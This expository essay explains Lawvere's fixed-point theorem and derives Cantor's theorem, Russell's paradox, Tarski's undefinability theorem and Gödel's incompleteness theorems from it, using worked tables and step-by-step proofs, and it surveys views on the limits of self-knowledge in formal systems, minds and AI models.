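# Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem and the Limits of Complete Self-Knowledge

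## What it means for a system to represent itself

Lawvere's fixed-point theorem is a result in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. F. William Lawvere published it in 1969 in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, which was reprinted in 2006 with his commentary. Mathematicians had long noticed that four arguments look alike: Georg Cantor's proof that some infinities are larger than others, Bertrand Russell's paradox about sets, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Alfred Tarski's theorem that a rich enough formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Lawvere showed that all four share one algebraic structure. In each, the things under study also serve as descriptions of one another and of themselves. People therefore cite the theorem when they discuss whether any system, such as a formal theory,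 a computer program, a person or an AI model, could hold a complete and correct account of itself.

A system's representation of itself might be a copy of its own description, a set of correct answers to every question about how it behaves, or a record of its whole present state. The literature often fails to distinguish these. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines a self-referential entity as one that contains a representation of its own "structure, state, or rules", and it discusses Gödel's theorem alongside programs that print their own text. Gödel's theorem limits what a theory can answer, whereas printing one's own text only requires copying, which is easy.

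### A copy, a set of answers, a record

Almost every living cell carries a description of itself in its DNA and uses it in two ways. Ribosomes translate parts of it into proteins, and polymerases copy it letter by letter, regardless of what the letters mean. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* recounts how the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the same double use for an abstract self-reproducing machine before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In his scheme, the description covers only the machine, and the machine copies the description as it would any other string of symbols. This avoids an infinite regress in which the description would also have to include a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on. Programs that print their own source code use the same trick.

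A system can have a copy of itself without knowing what the copy implies. A company, for example, can have the full source code of its payroll software and still have to run the software to find out what it does with a birth date of 29 February.

Answers about behaviour raise a different difficulty. People can usually say in advance whether they will order coffee or tea, without knowing anything about their own neurons. But suppose someone has resolved to order whichever drink they have just said they will not order. Any prediction they announce will then be wrong. A friend who writes down a guess and keeps it hidden may well be right, so the problem is not a lack of information about the person. A complete set of answers has to cover cases like this, because it must be right for every input the system could receive, including inputs built from the system's own answers. Svozil (2016), in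 *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, quotes a similar claim that a language cannot give a complete account of itself, because it cannot define the truth of its own sentences.

The classic illustration of a system that records its whole present state is a map. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined levelling a patch of English ground and drawing on it a perfect map of England, one that shows every marking on the surface. Because the map is itself a marking on that surface, it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a still smaller one, and so on without end. If any map in the series had no map inside it, the original would not be perfect. Royce granted that nobody could physically make such a map, but he did not think the idea was contradictory. He used it as an example of the infinite as defined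 by the German mathematician Richard Dedekind, who called a system infinite if its elements can be paired one to one with the elements of only a part of it.

A finite system has no such pairing, as counting shows. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 joint positions, while nine of them have only 512. If the nine hold a record of all ten, at least two positions of the ten must share a record and can't be distinguished by it. A laptop that saves its memory to disk before hibernating avoids this problem because the record is kept outside the memory. A record can also be incomplete because it takes too long to make. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* takes far longer to write about each part of his life than to live it, so he falls further behind with every volume. According to *Physical unknowables*, the philosopher Karl Popper used this example in 1950 when writing about self-reference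 in physics.

### The vocabulary

Lawvere's theorem bears most directly on answers, and stating it takes a handful of terms.

A *function*, or map, assigns exactly one output to each input. A price list is a function from goods to prices. Only the pairing of inputs with outputs matters, so two programs that work differently compute the same function if they always return the same output for the same input.

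Suppose we have a collection of descriptions, each of which yields an answer for any input, and the inputs are those same descriptions. Write E(a, x) for the answer that description a yields for input x. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, calls the two-place function E a *representation table*. Each description a is a *row* of the table, and the possible answers make up the *answer set* B, which is often just yes and no, or 1 and 0. A row represents a function if the two agree for every input. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) gives an informal reading in which a collection can "talk about itself" when its elements represent properties of that same collection.

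A system can take descriptions as inputs because they have *codes*. A code is a number or string that names a formula or a program. For example, a computer stores a program on disk as a file of 0s and 1s that other programs can open. A word-counting program can even count the words in its own source text.

That last run belongs to the *diagonal* of the table, the entries E(a, a) where a description is applied to itself. Adjectives have a diagonal too. "Polysyllabic" has several syllables, so it describes itself and its diagonal entry is yes. "Monosyllabic" also has several, so its entry is no. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* uses this table to reconstruct an old puzzle about the word "heterological", which means "does not describe itself". The word describes itself exactly if it does not. Higuchi is somewhat cautious about the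 puzzle, because ordinary language has no ready-made table that settles whether each adjective describes each word. The puzzle can motivate a formal theory of representation, but it cannot replace one.

A *fixed point* of a map g is a value b that g leaves unchanged, so that g(b) = b. Halving has the fixed point 0. Adding 1 has no fixed point among the whole numbers. A map that changes every value is *fixed-point-free*, as negation is on "yes" and "no". If the answer set also contains "unknown", and negation leaves "unknown" unchanged, then negation has a fixed point. Other maps on a three-valued set can still be fixed-point-free. Yanofsky gives one on "true", "false" and "meaningless" that sends "true" to "false" and the other two values to "true".

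A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, both of which a machine could check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a theory as *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *complete* if it proves one or the other for every sentence of its language. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, which makes it complete but useless, so logicians care about theories that are both consistent and complete. One such theory is the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which Mojżesz Presburger proved complete in 1929. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no formal theory with enough arithmetic in it can be both. Completeness in this sense differs from complete self-knowledge because it concerns whatever sentences the theory's language contains, and these need not be about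 the theory.

A function is *computable* if a mechanical procedure can produce its output for every input in finitely many steps. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed different exact definitions in the 1930s, which turned out to be equivalent. A program that runs forever on some inputs computes a *partial function*, which may have no value for some inputs. A *total function* has a value for every input. The distinction becomes important when the rows of a table are arbitrary programs, because some cells may then be empty.

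### A table with a missing row

Take three programs with the codes 0, 1 and 2. Each accepts a code as input and returns 1 or 0. Their answers fill a 3-by-3 representation table, with the diagonal in bold:

| | input 0 | input 1 | input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| program 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| program 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| program 2 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The diagonal entries are 1, 0, 1. Flipping each one gives the function h(x) = 1 − E(x, x), with values 0, 1, 0. None of the three programs computes h, because each gives a different output from h when the input is its own code. Program 0 returns 1 for input 0, where h returns 0. Program 1 returns 0 for input 1, where h returns 1, and program 2 returns 1 for input 2, where h returns 0.

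The flip keeps h out of the table. The unflipped diagonal, 1, 0, 1, is in the table as the row of program 0. But if some program a had h as its row, its answer to its own code would satisfy E(a, a) = 1 − E(a, a). That answer would be a fixed point of the flip, which has none. Lawvere's theorem generalizes this observation from the flip to any map.

The obvious repair is to write a fourth program that computes h. The difficulty is that the inputs are codes of programs, so a new program brings a new column along with its new row. Program 3 returns 0, 1, 0 for the old inputs, as intended, but it must also return something for input 3, which is its own code. Suppose it returns 1:

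| | input 0 | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| program 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| program 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| program 2 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| program 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

The new diagonal is 1, 0, 1, 1, and its flip is 0, 1, 0, 0. Program 3 agrees with the flipped diagonal on the first three inputs and disagrees on the last. If it had returned 0 for its own code, the flipped diagonal would have ended in 1, so they would still disagree. Overwriting an old program also fails. If h replaces program 0's row in the original table, the diagonal becomes 0, 0, 1 and the missing row becomes 1, 1, 0. Higuchi observes that a larger table cannot help, because the flipped diagonal differs from each new row at that row's own diagonal entry.

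For tables this small, counting is enough to show that a row is missing. Three inputs with two possible answers each allow eight different rows, and the table has room for three. With four inputs, there are sixteen possible rows and room for four. The diagonal argument also identifies a specific missing row, and it still works when the table is infinite, which is the case Cantor needed it for. In the proof that Yanofsky reproduces in translation, Cantor supposes that every real number z between 0 and 1 has been paired with a function that takes only the values 0 and 1. He then builds another such function that, for every z, differs at z from the function paired with z.

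The changed cells do not have to lie on the diagonal. Yanofsky points out that the argument works as long as the changes touch every row. In the 3-by-3 table, one can flip program 1's answer to input 0, program 2's answer to input 1 and program 0's answer to input 2. The result, 1, 0, 0, is also missing from the table. No program receives its own code as input in this version, so Yanofsky asks, without answering, whether self-reference really plays a role in these theorems. The diagonal is still the simplest choice, and it is the one that relates naturally to self-knowledge, because its entries are the answers that programs give about themselves.

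Anyone who can see the 3-by-3 table can write down the missing row (0, 1, 0), and a different trio of programs could include it. Yanofsky draws a similar conclusion about the whole family of arguments: "there are really no paradoxes. There are limitations."

### Four views of what follows

Writers who apply such arguments to minds and machines have reached four different positions. The first is that every agent has a blind spot about itself. This view has roots in Popper's 1950 argument, described in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018), that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) defends the view for AI systems. J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later Roger Penrose, argued that human minds escape the limit because people can see the truth of a formula that a given consistent machine cannot produce. Others hold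 that designers can work around the limit by restricting which functions a table has to represent or by changing what counts as an answer, and Higuchi works through a mathematical model in which the rows do represent every permitted function. The most sceptical position is that the theorem seldom applies to real minds and AI systems in the way people claim. Lawvere, who wrote the 1969 paper to "demystify" Gödel and Tarski, later complained of the "extra-mathematical publicity movements" around Gödel's result.

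## Lawvere's theorem and its proof

The 3-by-3 table of programs had no row for its flipped diagonal, because such a row would have given the flip a fixed point. Lawvere's theorem uses the same reasoning in the other direction. If a table has a row for every function, then every map on its answer set has a fixed point. Lawvere stated this for categories, but the version for ordinary sets contains the whole argument.

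### The version for sets

Let A be a set of descriptions, B the answer set and E the representation table. Suppose every function from A to B is a row of E. Then every map g from B to B has a fixed point. The proof takes six steps.

1. Take any map g from B to B.
2. Define a function h from A to B by h(x) = g(E(x, x)). To find h(x), look up the diagonal entry for x and apply g to it.
3. By assumption h is a row, so some description a satisfies E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
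4. This holds for every x, so it holds when x is a. Hence E(a, a) = h(a).
5. By the definition of h, h(a) = g(E(a, a)).
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

The proof constructs the fixed point directly, without arguing by contradiction. Given the description a, the fixed point is the answer that a yields about itself. Bauer (2019) writes the whole proof in one line in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*.

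Only step 3 uses the assumption, and only for one function, h. The proof can therefore work even when most rows are missing. The 3-by-3 table has the rows 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, but not the other five possible rows. If g sends both answers to 1, then h is 1, 1, 1, which is the row of program 2, and E(2, 2) = 1 is a fixed point of g. If g sends both answers to 0, then h is 0, 0, 0, which is not in the table. The proof then doesn't produce a fixed point, although 0 is one, so a missing row doesn't show that g has no fixed point.

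Yanofsky remarks that the proof needs rows only for functions built the way h is. Roberts (2021) goes further in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* and states the theorem for a single g and a single row.

The theorem needs some such assumption, but it is easy to leave out. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) states the theorem for any assignment of self-maps of X to the elements of X, without requiring that the assignment include every self-map. That version fails when X contains only 0 and 1 and both are assigned the identity map. Both rows of the table are then 0, 1, and the flip, which swaps 0 and 1, still has no fixed point.

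### Cantor and Russell

The contrapositive of the theorem is the diagonal argument. If some map g on B has no fixed point, then no table with descriptions A and answers B has every function from A to B as a row. For any such table, the function h that applies g to each diagonal entry is missing.

Cantor's theorem is the case where the only answers are yes and no, and g is negation. A subset of A amounts to a function on A whose value is yes for members of the subset and no for everything else. Suppose someone pairs each whole number n with a set of whole numbers S(n), hoping to cover all such sets. The table entry E(n, x) is yes if x belongs to S(n). The function h then describes the set of all numbers n that do not belong to their own S(n). If S(0) is the even numbers, S(1) the primes and S(2) the squares, this set leaves out 0, which is even, and contains 1 and 2, since 1 is not prime and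 2 is not a square. The set therefore differs from every S(n) at the number n.

The argument works for any set A, finite or infinite. A has at least as many subsets as elements, since each element x gives a subset {x}, and Cantor's theorem shows that it has strictly more. Starting from an infinite set and repeatedly taking the set of all subsets therefore gives an endless series of larger infinities. Roberts points out that Cantor worked with sequences of the letters m and w and exchanged one letter for the other. Textbooks usually apply the argument to decimal expansions instead.

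Russell's paradox needs no pairing, because membership already gives a table for sets. Let the descriptions be sets, and let E(a, x) be yes if x is a member of a. With negation as g, h(x) is yes exactly when x is not a member of itself. A row for h would be a set R of all such x, and R would be a member of itself exactly if it were not. The diagonal argument therefore refutes early set theory's assumption that every property of sets determines a set, which amounts to assuming that every yes-or-no function is a row.

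No set has exactly those members. Yanofsky compares this with the old puzzle of a village whose barber shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and nobody else. People accept that no such village exists, but they find it more disheartening that a collection fails to form a set.

### The version for categories

A *category* consists of objects and maps between them. A map from A to B and a map from B to C compose to give a map from A to C. Composition is associative, and each object has an identity map, which leaves any map it is composed with unchanged. Sets and functions form a category, as do ordered sets with order-preserving functions, and topological spaces with continuous functions. The objects of a category need not have elements, so Lawvere had to use maps to express everything that the proof for sets does with elements, which takes three constructions.

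- A *terminal object*, written 1, has exactly one map to it from every object. Among sets, any one-element set will do. A *point* of A is a map from 1 to A, which for sets picks out one element.
- A *product* A × B is an object such that a map into it from any object X amounts to a pair of maps, one from X to A and one from X to B. Pairing the identity map of A with itself gives the *diagonal map* from A to A × A. For sets, it sends x to (x, x).
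- An *exponential*, written B^A, plays the part of the collection of all maps from A to B. Maps from X to B^A correspond exactly to maps from X × A to B. When X is A, this means that assigning a function to each description carries the same information as the two-place table E.

A *cartesian closed category* has a terminal object and all binary products and exponentials. Lawvere calls a map from A to B^A *weakly point-surjective* if, for every map f from A to B, some point a of A satisfies E(a, x) = f(x) for every point x of A, where E(a, x) is the value at x of the map assigned to a. Lawvere proved in 1969 that if a cartesian closed category contains such a map, every map g from B to B has a fixed point, meaning a point b of B with g(b) = b.

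The proof is a diagonal argument. Given a map g from B to B, define h from A to B by composing the diagonal map from A to A × A, the table E from A × A to B, and g, so that h(x) = g(E(x, x)). By weak point-surjectivity, there is a point a of A with E(a, x) = h(x) for every point x of A. Setting x = a gives E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

The word "weakly" is there because two maps can agree at every point and still differ. Consider sets that each come with a reflection, an operation that restores every element when applied twice, and let the maps be the functions that respect the reflections. A point of such a set is an element that its reflection leaves in place. The set {left, right}, whose reflection swaps the two elements, has no points. Its identity map and its swap are different maps, yet they agree at every point because there are no points where they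 could disagree. Lawvere uses a separate term, *point-surjective*, for the case where every map from A to B is itself a row and does not merely match one at points. The weaker condition is enough for the proof, which compares E(a, x) and h(x) only at the point a.

Other ways of weakening the condition fail. Category theory usually replaces onto functions with *epimorphisms*, but among well-behaved spaces a map can be an epimorphism if it merely comes arbitrarily close to everything in its target. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in a wiki on category theory, gives a counterexample in which the descriptions are whole numbers and the answers are positions on a circle. One can make an infinite list of sequences of positions, which serve as the rows, so that for any sequence and any finite set of inputs, some row comes as close as one likes to the sequence on those inputs. Let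 g rotate the circle by a quarter turn, which moves every position. Some row comes within one degree of h on the first million inputs. But row n differs from h by a quarter turn at input n, so that row must come after the first million rows. The rows can therefore approximate every function on any finite set of inputs even though each row differs from h at its own number.

The statement of the theorem uses exponentials, but the proof uses the table E and never the object B^A. Lawvere therefore restated the result for any category with finite products, including the terminal object. In that form, if the rows of a table E from A × A to B match every map from A to B at points, then no map from B to B moves every point. Lawvere first derived this by embedding the category in a larger one that has exponentials, then called the derivation "somewhat ridiculous", because the direct proof is just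 as short. He still thought exponentials were the natural setting, since one would hardly think of calling a condition on E "surjectivity" without picturing E as a family of functions. The restatement is useful because the formulas of a logical theory form a category with products that may have no exponentials, and Lawvere's results on truth and provability are about categories of that kind.

### Why fewer maps matter

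Among ordinary sets, the positive form of the theorem has almost no instances. Suppose B has at least two elements, b and c. The map that sends b to c and everything else to b has no fixed point, so by the diagonal argument no table can have every function from A to B as a row. If B has exactly one element, there is only one function from A to B, and it appears as a row whenever A is nonempty. If A is empty, the table has no rows, so the empty function is missing from it. If B is empty and A is not, the table cannot exist because there are no values to fill its cells. For sets, the hypothesis therefore holds exactly when A is nonempty and B has one element, so a system can represent every function on its own descriptions only when those functions have a single possible value.

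Interesting positive cases therefore need a category with fewer maps, so that the rows have fewer functions to represent and there are fewer maps g that might move every answer. For example, there are 27 functions from the set {0, 1, 2} to itself. In *Ouroboros avatars*, Soto-Andrade, Jaramillo and colleagues find that only three of them preserve addition modulo 3: multiplication by 0, by 1 and by 2. All three leave 0 fixed.

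Allowing only order-preserving maps can have a similar effect. If the answers are "nothing yet" and "yes", with "nothing yet" below "yes", only three maps from this set to itself preserve the order, the identity and the two constant maps, and each has a fixed point. The swap has no fixed point, but it reverses the order, so it is not a map of the category. This removes the obstacle but does not supply a table that meets Lawvere's condition. Such tables exist, for instance, on the spaces that the logician Dana Scott built around 1970, where each element also acts as a function on the whole space.

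If we restrict which maps are permitted, the table must also be a permitted map. Suppose the permitted maps are polynomials on the whole numbers from 0 upwards, with coefficients from the same set, such as x² + 3x + 1. We can number the polynomials in one variable and let E(a, x) be the value of polynomial number a at x. Every permitted map from the whole numbers to themselves is then a row of the table. Adding 1 is a permitted map with no fixed point, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because E is not a polynomial in a and x.

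This example is consistent with Lawvere's theorem, which doesn't apply to E because E is not a polynomial in a and x and so does not belong to the category. The function h(x) = E(x, x) + 1 is not a polynomial either, so the table need not have a row for it. A table can thus represent every function of some kind, even where a map of that kind changes every answer, as long as the table itself is not of that kind.

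### What later authors changed

In 2003 Yanofsky proved everything for sets and functions, without category theory, but warned that the positive examples involve sets with extra structure and functions that preserve it. Roberts shows that this approach gives up very little generality. Lawvere's condition and conclusion involve only points, so one can treat maps that agree at every point as the same map, as with the identity and the swap on {left, right}. Every object then amounts to its set of points with some structure, and every map to a function between such sets.

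Roberts then asked which properties of products the proof uses, and found that it needs only copying, a way to pass from x to the pair (x, x) that is compatible with the maps that pick out points. It does not need a way to recover x or y from a pair (x, y), and any fixed object can replace the terminal object. For example, take countably infinite sets and allow only functions that are *finite-to-one*, which means that each output comes from finitely many inputs. The function that sends (x, y) to x is not allowed, because infinitely many pairs share the same x, so the usual pairs do not form a product in Lawvere's sense. Yet if E is a finite-to-one table of whole numbers, the function E(x, x) + 1 is also finite-to-one and is missing from the table. In logical terms, the argument still works without the rules for discarding or reordering premises, as long as a premise may be used twice.

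Lawvere's map takes a description to the function it describes. *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (2026) uses a map in the opposite direction, from a function to a description of it, like Gödel's numbering of formulas. Neither theorem appears to imply the other in general, but the paper's theorem yields Lawvere's when the category also contains a map that chooses a description for each function.

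The converse of Lawvere's theorem would be that fixed points always come from self-description. In *Self-reference and fixed points*, Soto-Andrade and Varela (1984) proved a stronger form of the theorem and, on the converse, conjectured that any structure whose self-maps all have fixed points is a *retract* of a reflexive domain. A reflexive domain is a space, like Scott's, that one can identify with the space of its own permitted functions. R is a retract of D if there are maps i from R to D and r from D to R such that r(i(x)) = x for every x in R.

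Retracts inherit fixed points. Given a map g on R, sending x to i(g(r(x))) defines a map on D, so it has a fixed point d. Applying r to both sides of d = i(g(r(d))) gives r(d) = g(r(d)), so r(d) is a fixed point of g. The hard part is finding a suitable D for every R. Soto-Andrade and Varela did this for *chain-complete* ordered sets, in which every chain has a least upper bound, with continuous maps between them.

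Brouwer's theorem is a natural test of the same idea. It states that every continuous map from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point, and its usual proofs involve no apparent self-reference. In *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) examined several senses in which the theorem does and does not follow from Lawvere's, and derived it from a suitable generalization of Lawvere's theorem. So a fixed point alone is poor evidence that the system behind the map describes itself in any ordinary sense.

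The theorem is also limited in which transformations it covers. The map g acts on answers, so it cannot depend on how a description is written. The theorem does not cover an operation that gives different results for two programs with identical behaviour on the grounds that one has a longer text. *The gate of self-address* (2026) draws the boundary there, and notes that programs which sometimes give no answer are not in themselves a problem for Lawvere's scheme.

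### A test for applications

To apply the theorem, one has to name the descriptions, the answers, the table, and a map on the answers that has no fixed point. The descriptions must also be able to serve as inputs, and the function h that the map produces must be one of the functions the table was supposed to represent. Cantor's and Russell's arguments meet all these requirements. A puzzle by the French mathematician Jules Richard, which Yanofsky puts in the same form, seems to meet them too.

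| Argument | Descriptions | Answers | Table entry E(a, x) | Map with no fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | elements of a set, each paired with a subset | yes, no | whether x is in the subset paired with a | negation |
| Russell | sets | yes, no | whether x is a member of a | negation |
| Richard | numbered English phrases that define a number between 0 and 1 | digits 0 to 9 | digit x of the number that phrase a defines | replace d by 9 − d |

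In Richard's case h gives the digits of a number that no phrase on the list defines. But "the number whose nth digit is nine minus the nth digit of the number defined by the nth phrase" is an English phrase, and it seems to define that number. Yanofsky admits to having no explanation of why the paradox remains. The problem is probably with the table. Whether this phrase belongs on the list depends on whether it defines a number, which depends in turn on what is on the list. If it were the kth phrase, the kth digit of its number would have to equal nine minus itself, which is impossible. English usage does not settle which phrases define numbers, so there is no complete table to which the theorem could apply.

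Other applications fail because there is no diagonal. For example, programs that play noughts and crosses take board positions as inputs and return squares to play. Replacing each square with the next one, and the last with the first, is a map without a fixed point. Yet every function from positions to squares is a row in the table of all such programs, because a programmer can write it out as a finite list. There is no contradiction, because a board position is not a program and so E(a, a) has no meaning. Yanofsky's version of the argument, which changes cells off the diagonal, does not apply either. It requires at least as many inputs as descriptions, and there are only a few thousand positions but infinitely many programs.

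## What a formal theory can say about itself

Arithmetic has a diagonal, unlike the programs that play noughts and crosses, because a formula can take its own code as input. Its formulas are about numbers, and every formula has a number as its code. In the last part of the 1969 paper, Lawvere used this to derive Tarski's theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from the fixed-point theorem. Each derivation takes only a few lines because Lawvere assumes the theory can handle codes, whereas Gödel had to prove that it can.

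### Formulas as maps

Lawvere turns a theory into a category with two basic objects, A and 2. A stands for the things the theory is about, here numbers, and 2 stands for truth values. A map from A to 2 is a formula with one free variable, such as "x is even", and a map from A × A to 2 is a formula with two. A point of A is a constant such as 6, and a point of 2 is a sentence. Composition is substitution, so composing 6 with "x is even" gives the sentence "6 is even". Two formulas count as the same map if the theory proves them equivalent.

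All provable sentences therefore form a single point of 2, called *true*, and all refutable sentences form another, called *false*. Despite its name, 2 can have more than two points, because a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes gives a third and its negation gives a fourth. A consistent theory is complete exactly when *true* and *false* are the only points. Negation is a map from 2 to 2, and in a consistent theory it has no fixed point, since a sentence provably equivalent to its own negation would yield a contradiction.

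Suppose the theory has a formula Sat(c, a) that expresses "a satisfies the formula with code c". That is, for every formula φ with one free variable there is a constant c such that, for every constant a, the theory proves that Sat(c, a) is equivalent to φ(a). This is Lawvere's condition of weak point-surjectivity, with Sat as the representation table. Negation has no fixed point in a consistent theory, so no consistent theory has such a formula. If one did, "not Sat(x, x)" would have a code c, and Sat(c, c) would be provably equivalent to its own negation.

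### From satisfaction to truth and provability

A truth formula has one input, the code of a sentence. If d is a code of the sentence σ, the theory should prove that True(d) is equivalent to σ. Lawvere also assumes that the theory has a term for substitution, subst(c, a), which gives a code of φ(a) when c is the code of φ. For example, if c is the code of "x is even", subst(c, 6) is a code of "6 is even". Then True(subst(c, a)) is provably equivalent to φ(a), which makes it a satisfaction formula. Since a consistent theory cannot have a satisfaction formula, a consistent theory that can express substitution cannot define truth for its own sentences.

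A provability formula has to meet a weaker condition than a truth formula. Lawvere requires only a formula Pr such that, when d is a code of σ, the theory proves Pr(d) if and only if it proves σ. Suppose a consistent theory has such a formula and is complete. If it proves σ, it also proves Pr(d). If it does not prove σ, it does not prove Pr(d) either, so by completeness it refutes both. In both cases Pr(d) and σ are provably equivalent, so Pr is a truth formula, which is impossible. A consistent theory that can express substitution and represent its own provability is therefore incomplete.

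In an appendix to the reprint, Lawvere restates the contrast using satisfaction alone. Sat(c, a) and φ(a) are allowed to differ unless the theory settles both. A theory can have a formula Sat that meets this condition. If the theory were complete, it would settle everything, so Sat(c, a) and φ(a) could never differ, and the argument about negation would work.

### The diagonal lemma

Lawvere's results apply to theories that meet certain conditions, but the fixed-point theorem does not show that any particular theory meets them. Higuchi gives the construction needed to show this for theories that extend Peano arithmetic (PA) and whose axioms a program can list. PA is the standard set of axioms for addition, multiplication and induction on the whole numbers.

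Let d(n) be the code of the sentence produced by replacing the free variable in the formula with code n with the numeral for n. This operation is mechanical, so PA can represent it with a formula D(x, y). For each number n, PA proves that d(n) is the only y for which D(n, y) holds.

The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula α(y) there is a sentence G such that the theory proves G equivalent to α(⌜G⌝), where ⌜G⌝ is the numeral for G's code. The proof has four steps.

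1. Let β(x) be the formula "there is a y such that D(x, y) and α(y)", which amounts to "d(x) has the property α".
2. Let e be the code of β.
3. Let G be the sentence β(e). By the definition of d, the code of G is d(e).
4. The theory proves that d(e) is the only y for which D(e, y) holds. It therefore proves that G is equivalent to α applied to d(e), which is the code of G.

If α(y) is "y is even", G is equivalent to the statement that G's own code is even. The same construction works in English. Yanofsky cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation". Writing the phrase after its own quotation gives a sentence that refers to itself without using the word "this".

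If α is the negation of a supposed truth formula, the lemma gives a sentence L provably equivalent to "L is not true", and Tarski's theorem follows again. Higuchi notes that this does not rule out a truth formula in a stronger theory, or one that covers only some of the theory's sentences.

The lemma also has positive uses. Yanofsky describes a sentence, due to the logician Rohit Parikh, that is equivalent to "this sentence has no proof of fewer than n symbols", for some very large n. If PA is consistent, it can prove the sentence by checking every shorter string, but every proof has at least n symbols. Yet PA has a short proof that the sentence is provable. If the sentence had no proof, it would have no short one, so it would be true, and the long check would then prove it.

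### Codes do not respect provable equivalence

The sentence G in the diagonal lemma looks like a Lawvere fixed point of the operation that takes any sentence σ to α(⌜σ⌝). Yanofsky derives the lemma that way, treating provably equivalent formulas as identical. Higuchi warns that this step needs care, because codes belong to strings of symbols. The formulas "x is even" and "x is even and 0 = 0" are provably equivalent, but their codes differ. If n is the code of the first, the formula "z = n" is true of the first code and false of the second. Applying a formula to a code can therefore give different answers for two formulas that the category treats as a single map.

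The operation is therefore not a map from 2 to 2 in Lawvere's category, so the fixed-point theorem does not apply to it. Higuchi's proof avoids the difficulty by working with codes throughout. Lawvere's own arguments are also unaffected, because the only map they apply to answers is negation, which respects provable equivalence, and they require a code for only one of the equivalent versions of each formula.

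### Two assumptions for the first incompleteness theorem

Taking α to be "y is the code of an unprovable sentence" gives a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "G has no proof". Higuchi distinguishes the requirements for showing that the theory cannot prove G from those for showing that it cannot refute G.

Consistency is enough to ensure that the theory does not prove G. If it did, the proof would have a code, and from that code the theory could prove that G has a proof. But the theory also proves that G is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof, so it would prove that statement too and be inconsistent.

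Showing that the theory cannot refute G requires a stronger assumption than consistency. If the theory refuted G, it would prove that G has a proof. This would be false, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. Higuchi therefore assumes that the theory is *Σ₁-sound*, which means that whenever it proves that some number has a mechanically checkable property, there really is such a number.

Consistency is not enough. If a theory T is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "T is inconsistent". The enlarged theory proves, falsely, that 0 = 1 has a proof from T's axioms, and hence from its own. Since everything follows from a contradiction, it also proves that its own sentence G has a proof, and so it refutes G. It fails Lawvere's condition on Pr because it proves that 0 = 1 is provable but does not prove 0 = 1.

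J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by applying the lemma to a different sentence. Rosser's sentence R is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of not-R with a smaller code". Suppose a consistent theory proved R, with a proof whose code was n. No number smaller than n would be the code of a proof of not-R, and the theory could prove this case by case and so refute R. Suppose instead that the theory refuted R, with a proof whose code was m. It could then prove, again case by case, that no number up to m is the code of a proof of R. Any proof of R would therefore have a larger code than the proof of not-R, so the theory would prove R. Both cases contradict the theory's consistency, so it can neither prove nor refute R.

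G has no proof in a consistent theory, so G is true of the whole numbers. Lucas's argument about human minds starts from that observation.

### The second incompleteness theorem

Let Con(T) be the sentence "no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T cannot prove Con(T). The proof carries out the first half of the previous argument inside T. That half shows that if T is consistent, G has no proof in T. If T can prove this conditional, it proves that Con(T) implies G. So if T proved Con(T), it would also prove G and would therefore be inconsistent.

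Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, lists the standard conditions that make this work:

- If T proves σ, then T proves "σ is provable".
- T proves that if "σ implies τ" and σ are both provable, then so is τ.
- T proves that if σ is provable, then "σ is provable" is provable.

The next argument takes place inside T and assumes that G is provable. By the third condition, "G is provable" is provable. But T proves that G implies "G is not provable", so by the first two conditions "G is not provable" is also provable. Hence 0 = 1 is provable. T therefore proves that if G is provable, T is inconsistent.

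Writing this out in full is laborious. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) describes doing so with the AI model Claude. To prove "X implies A", a mathematician usually assumes X and derives A. The rule that permits this is a theorem about the formal system, so the proof could not use it from inside that system. Claude had to derive "X implies A" at each line where a textbook would have only A.

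Lawvere's appendix suggests that extending the categorical approach to the second theorem may require a specific relation between formulas and their numbers. Rosser's idea shows why. Call a proof of σ a *Rosser proof* if no proof of not-σ has a smaller code. In a consistent theory T, the sentences with Rosser proofs are exactly the provable ones. If T is also Σ₁-sound, "σ has a proof" and "σ has a Rosser proof" both meet Lawvere's condition on Pr. But T can prove that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. Let k be the code of a proof of "0 ≠ 1". T proves that no number up to k is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, and that any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code is not a Rosser proof. The second theorem therefore holds for "σ has a proof" but fails for "σ has a Rosser proof", even though both formulas pick out the same sentences.

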